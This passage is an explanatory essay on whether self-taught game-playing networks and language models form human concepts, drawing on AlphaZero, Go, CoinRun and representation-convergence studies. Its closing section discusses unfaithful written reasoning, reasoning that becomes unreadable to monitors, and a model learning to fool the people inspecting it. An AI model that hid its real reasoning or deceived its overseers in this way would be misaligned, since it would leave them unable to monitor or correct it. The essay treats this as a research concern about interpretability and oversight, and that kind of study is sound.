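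Schut's team suggests a simpler exchange, in which players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it responds. Its replies would show accurately how it plays, because they would be its actual moves. A grandmaster who preferred the bishop on e3 could find out what happens without the pawn on h6. The player would have to work out the reasons, but could test each guess immediately.

### What Go players learned from programs

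Go players have been learning from superhuman programs for years, mostly without an explanation of what the networks compute. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke Jie, the world's top player, after he lost all three games to a version of AlphaGo in 2017: "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later, the version that beat him lost 89 of 100 games to the self-taught AlphaGo Zero.

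*Computers and chess masters* summarises three studies of how human play has changed since then. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning appeared. Quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Shin and colleagues compared Go players who could use such a program with those in the Korean army, who could not. Only the players with access improved significantly.

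In a later study (2023), Shin and colleagues found that novel moves became more common and that this was associated with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports a remarkable increase in new opening ideas in human games between 2018 and 2021.

The comparison with army players provides a control that the chess study lacked. It is good evidence that access to the programs made people better, although army service may differ from civilian life in other ways that affect progress. It is weaker evidence of how they improved. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human players make the same move as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, and suggests that people may be copying the program's solutions. Copying works particularly well in the opening, where similar positions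 come up in many games. A player can memorise a good opening move without knowing why it is good or where else the idea would apply.

The link between novelty and quality doesn't rule this out by itself, because a move that is new to human games may be one that players first saw from a program. To show that they had learned a concept, players would have to find good moves in unfamiliar positions where the same idea applies. Schut's team tried to test this with its second set of puzzles. The Go studies also don't identify any particular concept that players learned, so we can't tell whether players acquired concepts that only machines had held or gave new weight to ideas they already had.

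## Why do self-taught networks form human concepts, and will other AI systems?

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing human games, yet simple probes could detect many human chess concepts in its activations. If chess itself makes these concepts useful, other capable systems should learn them too, and something similar may hold for other tasks. But the match could also depend on conditions that board games meet but other tasks may not, or on a level of ability that stronger systems will exceed.

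### What still matters ten moves later

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a general reason to expect shared concepts, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he starts by observing that most details of a physical system make no difference far away. The positions of balls bouncing around in a box soon become unpredictable, but the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. He hypothesizes that human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and that many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same ones. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical summary of his research, separates this claim from his mathematical description of such summaries, so the hypothesis could be true even if the mathematics needs changing.

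Wentworth was writing about the physical world, but we can apply his idea to chess by measuring distance in moves. Suppose White is a rook ahead and has a knight on c3. Ten moves later, the knight has probably moved, so its old square matters little, but the extra rook is probably still an advantage. A network that has to forecast the result therefore gains more from tracking material than from remembering exact squares. This fits the early importance of material in AlphaZero's forecasts and the Hex program's weak grasp of dead cells, since filling a dead cell has no effect on the rest of the game.

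However, small details of a chess position can decide the result. A single pawn on h6 determined whether AlphaZero's queen sacrifice won or lost. In such positions, the hypothesis gives no reason to expect a short summary.

One commenter on the post accepts that abstractions are useful but doubts that they are unique, because cultures and academic fields develop different ones even though human brains are nearly identical. Another cites traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third island and track its position relative to the stars as they sail between two others. Some anthropologists mistook the third island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators had just as much trouble understanding maps drawn from above. Both methods get a boat to the right island, but they suit different tools. AlphaZero and a grandmaster also have different tools, since AlphaZero's search explores far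 more lines than a person can.

Wentworth replies that minds need not share all their abstractions. People on an island near the equator, for example, may never need the concept of snow. He claims that two minds that both have the concept will mean the same thing by it. For game-playing networks, this predicts that a concept will match the human one exactly or not at all, but partial matches seem common. Stockfish's network evaluates king safety differently from the old formula, and KataGo's count of liberties apparently agrees with the human one except when stones form a ring. Wentworth could answer that the old formula was only a poor definition of a shared concept, because he accepts that people's definitions of snow can differ slightly. That answer works less well for KataGo, which loses games because of the difference.

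### Do networks converge on the same representation?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a related proposal, that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It suggests that this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and networks tend toward simple solutions.

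They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. With enough data, the similarity of its representations of a and b approaches

similarity = log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant

where P(a and b) is the probability that they occur together. If a and b each have a probability of 0.1 and occur together with a probability of 0.04, the logarithm is log 4, or about 1.39. This is true whether the network sees the events as pictures or reads about them, provided that each picture or text identifies its event completely. Real captions leave out most of what a picture contains. A chess position meets the condition much better, because a stack of planes and a line of text can record exactly the same facts. But AlphaZero learns by a different method, which the proof does not cover.

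To measure convergence, Huh's team used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision network and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then calculated the share of pairs that appeared in both lists. The overlap was larger for better language models, but the highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The team leaves open whether 0.16 is a strong match with some noise or a poor match.

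Later studies disagree about how to read such scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large networks can look alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. With few examples, long lists of activations resemble each other by chance. Deep networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the most similar pair. To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the whole comparison, and counted only similarity above the level the shuffled data could reach.

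The correction reduced the correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares all the similarities between items at once, but the correlation stayed near 0.85 for the measure based on nearest neighbours. Gröger's team concludes that networks increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that the correction can remove a real trend, so whole representations may still be converging.

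Even the agreement about neighbours may be quite coarse. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of items to choose from to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the score for one pair of networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many items, the networks can both choose sensibly and still differ, as when the vision network picks a car in the same pose and the language model picks a caption about the same model of car. The networks agreed on broad categories but arranged the items within a category differently. Koepke's team also found that recent language models no longer agree more with vision networks as they improve. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that this agreement still rises if the captions are clean and informative, although it remains far lower than the agreement between two networks of the same kind.

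These results make it plausible that independent chess networks would share broad concepts, such as who is ahead, and differ in the details. But the results only compare networks with each other, and two networks could agree on a concept that no person has. The consistency between AlphaZero's training runs has the same limitation. It suggests that the game and the training method make certain concepts more likely to form, but it doesn't show that those concepts are human.

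Some of the agreement may also come from the networks' design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.612 between trained language models and 0.864 between untrained ones with random parameters. The kind of chance resemblance that Gröger's team describes could explain part of the untrained models' high score, but similarity alone still does not show that two networks have learned the same thing about the world.

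Huh and colleagues warn that special-purpose systems might not converge, because a narrow task may allow shortcuts that are useless elsewhere. AlphaZero's chess network has a single task, so the pressure from many tasks can't easily explain its human concepts. If Huh and colleagues' account applies to chess at all, either the other two pressures must be the main causes, or the enormous variety of chess positions must have much the same effect as a variety of tasks.

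### Varied levels and readable features

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) supports the idea that variety matters. Hilton and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The agent saw only the screen and received a reward only for reaching the coin. A program generated the levels, so the agent kept meeting the same objects in new places.

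The researchers broke the activations into factors with the same method that McGrath's team used on AlphaZero, and found factors for coins, enemies, buzzsaws and other objects. They then edited the network to make it blind to buzzsaws. The share of levels that the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other losses hardly changed. The original agent lost 32.20% of levels to buzzsaws when they were invisible, so the edit blinded the network only partially, and it must have had other ways of detecting them.

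Nearly all the readable factors came from the third of five convolutional layers, where the network represented objects. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects from level to level, but not their appearance or the rules of the game. Hilton's team therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network will usually form readable features for one level of description, such as objects, when its training data vary enough at that level, but not otherwise. A network trained on few game levels can succeed by memorising them, so a general buzzsaw detector is useful only when buzzsaws keep appearing in new places.

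To test this, the team trained networks on different numbers of levels, and two researchers judged how many factors made sense. The table gives averages over two networks and both judges.

| Levels used in training | New levels completed | Factors judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

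All the networks completed over 99% of the levels they had trained on, so skill on familiar levels can't explain the difference. But the judgments of readability were rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the factors readable and the other only 8.75%. The researchers could also sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen, and they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. Hilton's team calls the hypothesis "highly unproven".

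Self-play gives a network plenty of variety, but KataGo's games rarely include large rings of stones in danger of capture. The diversity hypothesis therefore predicts that KataGo may never form a sound concept of them. Training on hand-picked examples of these rings helped only partly. The hypothesis can explain this if those examples also lacked variety, but the network's design may be a cause too.

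### Olah's conjecture about stronger systems

Chris Olah, whose team described the circuits for dogs' heads and circles, has suggested that as networks become more capable, they get easier to read over some ranges of ability and harder over others. This account comes from *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by Evan Hubinger, who warns that it is his own interpretation of Olah's views.

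Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are harder, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer. Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the less advanced AlexNet. He expects concepts to keep getting clearer up to about human level, then to remain crisp but become "quite alien".

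Wentworth's hypothesis and Olah's conjecture therefore predict much the same thing for networks up to human level, but their predictions differ for stronger networks. If the structure of the world or the game determines which summaries are useful, a stronger network should keep most of the human ones and add others. It might instead replace human concepts if they are only the best that a mind of human capacity can form. For example, a person can weigh only a few considerations at once, but a network could use a summary that combines fifty.

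The results from games support the rising part of Olah's curve. Many human concepts became easier to read as AlphaZero trained, and the CoinRun networks that performed best on new levels were also the easiest to read. Researchers have hardly tested the falling part, because they have mostly examined networks without search, few of which clearly play better than the best people. AlphaZero did match Stockfish's threats score less closely late in training, but this doesn't necessarily mean that its concept of a threat became less human.

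Probes for human concepts are also the wrong tool for this test, because a confused concept and an alien one would both get low scores. Olah's conjecture more specifically implies that the strongest networks will contain features that respond consistently but that nobody can name. Lin's chess players rated how consistent Leela's features were, but the paper does not report how many of the consistent features they failed to recognise.

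Hubinger thinks readability might not fall at all if human inspectors had help from other AI systems. An AI assistant might find a short description that people had missed, but people would then have to check that the description was faithful to the network and not merely convincing.

### Perfect play from a table

Chess already has players that no human can beat and that use no concepts at all. An endgame tablebase lists every possible position with a few given pieces, along with its result under perfect play. To build one, a program first marks every position in which the side to move is checkmated as lost. It then repeats two steps until nothing changes:

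- If the side to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, mark the position as won.
- If every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, mark the position as lost.

The remaining positions are draws. If the program also records how many steps it took to mark each position, the table shows the fastest win. The program doesn't need any information about king safety or active pieces.

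"The table lists no faster win" is a completely faithful explanation of a tablebase's move. Anyone can understand it, but it doesn't help a player find the right move in the next position. Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, worked on this gap between performance and understanding. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) lists the usual aims of machine learning, such as more accurate information or faster delivery, and adds intelligibility to the user. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) studied how to automate the development of concepts from examples, with chess endgames among their subjects.

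In some parts of a tablebase, one simple rule replaces a great many entries. For example, when a lone king chases a pawn that has no help from its own king, players imagine a square whose side runs from the pawn to the end of the board. If the chasing king can step inside the square, it catches the pawn. Experts have had more trouble with other endings. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* recalls that masters and grandmasters failed to beat a computer that used a tablebase to defend a four-piece ending, and laughed in amazement at its defence.

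But failing at the board does not prove that no principle exists. According to the same article, Peter Leko, then a talented 14-year-old, was sure he could win with a queen against a rook, but failed. By breakfast the next day he had worked out a strategy in his head, and he showed that it worked by playing flawlessly against the computer. If the researchers had stopped the evening before, this endgame would have seemed beyond human understanding.

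Tablebases play perfectly without any human concepts, so strength alone can't explain why AlphaZero has them. A more likely reason is that its network is too small to store the answers. There are about 915 million ways to place five different pieces on a chessboard, or about 114 million if mirror images and rotations count as one, and AlphaZero's residual blocks have only about 22 million weights for the whole of chess. The network therefore has to find quantities that are useful across many positions. People also have limited memories, and they had already found some of the best of these quantities. A system with much more capacity would have less need for them, though it might still find them if networks tend toward simple solutions anyway, as Huh's team suggests.

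### From AlphaZero to other systems

McGrath and colleagues argue that if AlphaZero has human concepts, other networks probably have them too. Their result shows that human concepts can arise without copying, since AlphaZero trained without human moves or labels. Researchers have also found recognisable concepts in self-taught networks for Hex and Go, in agents that push boxes, and in the CoinRun agent, which had to identify objects from screen pixels.

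Whether another AI system will form human concepts depends on how closely its situation resembles AlphaZero's, and chess is unusual in several ways. Its rules never change, the board is small, both players see all of it, and every game ends with a clear result. A system that manages a power grid or runs a business would have incomplete information about a changing world, and often couldn't tell clearly whether its decisions were good.

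People also shaped AlphaZero's task, even though it trained without human data. They built its input around pieces and squares, and chess is a human invention that has survived because people enjoy finding patterns in it. A game in which the best move depended on hundreds of unrelated details would have bored them, and nobody would have built a program to play it. The success in finding human concepts in networks that play chess, Go and Hex may partly reflect which games people keep, a selection that proteins and weather systems have not gone through.

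Even if a network had formed human concepts, they would be harder to detect in a field with no ready-made list of them. In such a field, a low probe score could easily mean that someone had defined the concept badly.

We can reasonably expect other networks with limited capacity to form useful human concepts when they learn well-defined tasks. But the AlphaZero result is little evidence about systems far beyond human ability, because the probes examined AlphaZero's network without the search that makes it superhuman.

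### Language models

Human concepts in a language model need less explanation, because the model learns to predict text that people wrote. A commenter on Wentworth's post notes that a system that must predict a picture's English caption benefits from representing the picture in terms English speakers use. In this respect, language models are more like Maia, which is trained to predict human moves, than like AlphaZero.

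But developers increasingly also train them by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, for example in mathematics, and training makes successful attempts more likely. As in self-play, the reward depends on the result, not on whether the model reached it as a person would. The model begins this stage with human concepts, and training favors keeping the ones that help it succeed. The findings from AlphaZero make it more likely that many will survive, since a network trained without human data developed similar concepts. But the reward doesn't preserve concepts that have stopped being useful, or require new ones to have human counterparts.

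*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses interventions to test whether representations in different language and vision models play the same role. It gives each word in a model's vocabulary a vector at a chosen layer, which is the direction in which changing the activations most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. The study finds that the vectors of different models mostly match after a rotation, which changes their directions but preserves their lengths and the angles between them.

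For example, suppose one model has the vectors (1, 0) for "dog" and (0.8, 0.6) for "cat", while another has (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). None of the coordinates match, but rotating the first model's vectors by 90 degrees gives the second's. A researcher who compared the models unit by unit would miss the agreement.

The study worked out the rotation from some of the words, then used it to map a word's vector from a text-only model into a model that describes images. Adding the vector to one region of an image changed the object that the second model reported in that region and nowhere else. This is better evidence than a similarity score because the vector had a specific, predictable effect on the output. But the method starts from a list of words, so it can find only concepts that people have named, and it can't measure how much of either model lies outside that vocabulary. Both models also learned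 from human language, so their agreement is no evidence about which concepts a system would form without it.

### Written reasoning and internal representations

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which AlphaZero can't do. Reading that text doesn't replace probing the activations, because the two are evidence about different things.

Readable text shows that a model can produce sentences in human terms. It doesn't show that those sentences report what led to the answer, which is the question of faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg raised. A model might write "the king is too exposed" but choose its move because of a quantity that only roughly follows king safety. Conversely, if training rewards only correct answers, a model's writing might drift into abbreviations and fragments that nobody can follow, while its activations represent king safety as clearly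 as before. Less readable reasoning therefore makes a model harder to monitor, but it doesn't show that the concepts inside have become less human.

Written reasoning has an advantage over an explanation added afterwards, because the model's earlier words feed into its later ones and so can be part of the calculation. Researchers can test this by changing a step in the text and checking whether the answer changes to match, much as they edited the discs represented in Othello-GPT. But a network can also compute a good deal between one word and the next without writing it down. Leela, for example, represented moves several steps ahead in a single pass through its layers.

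Developers could try to keep the two aligned by rewarding reasoning that looks right to people. According to Hubinger's post, Olah and his co-authors hoped that feedback on a model's decision process could teach it to make the right decisions for the right reasons, but warned that the model might instead learn to fool the people inspecting it. Nobody had a motive to train AlphaZero's activations to look like king safety, so when a probe finds king safety there, we at least know that the network did not learn it because researchers rewarded it.
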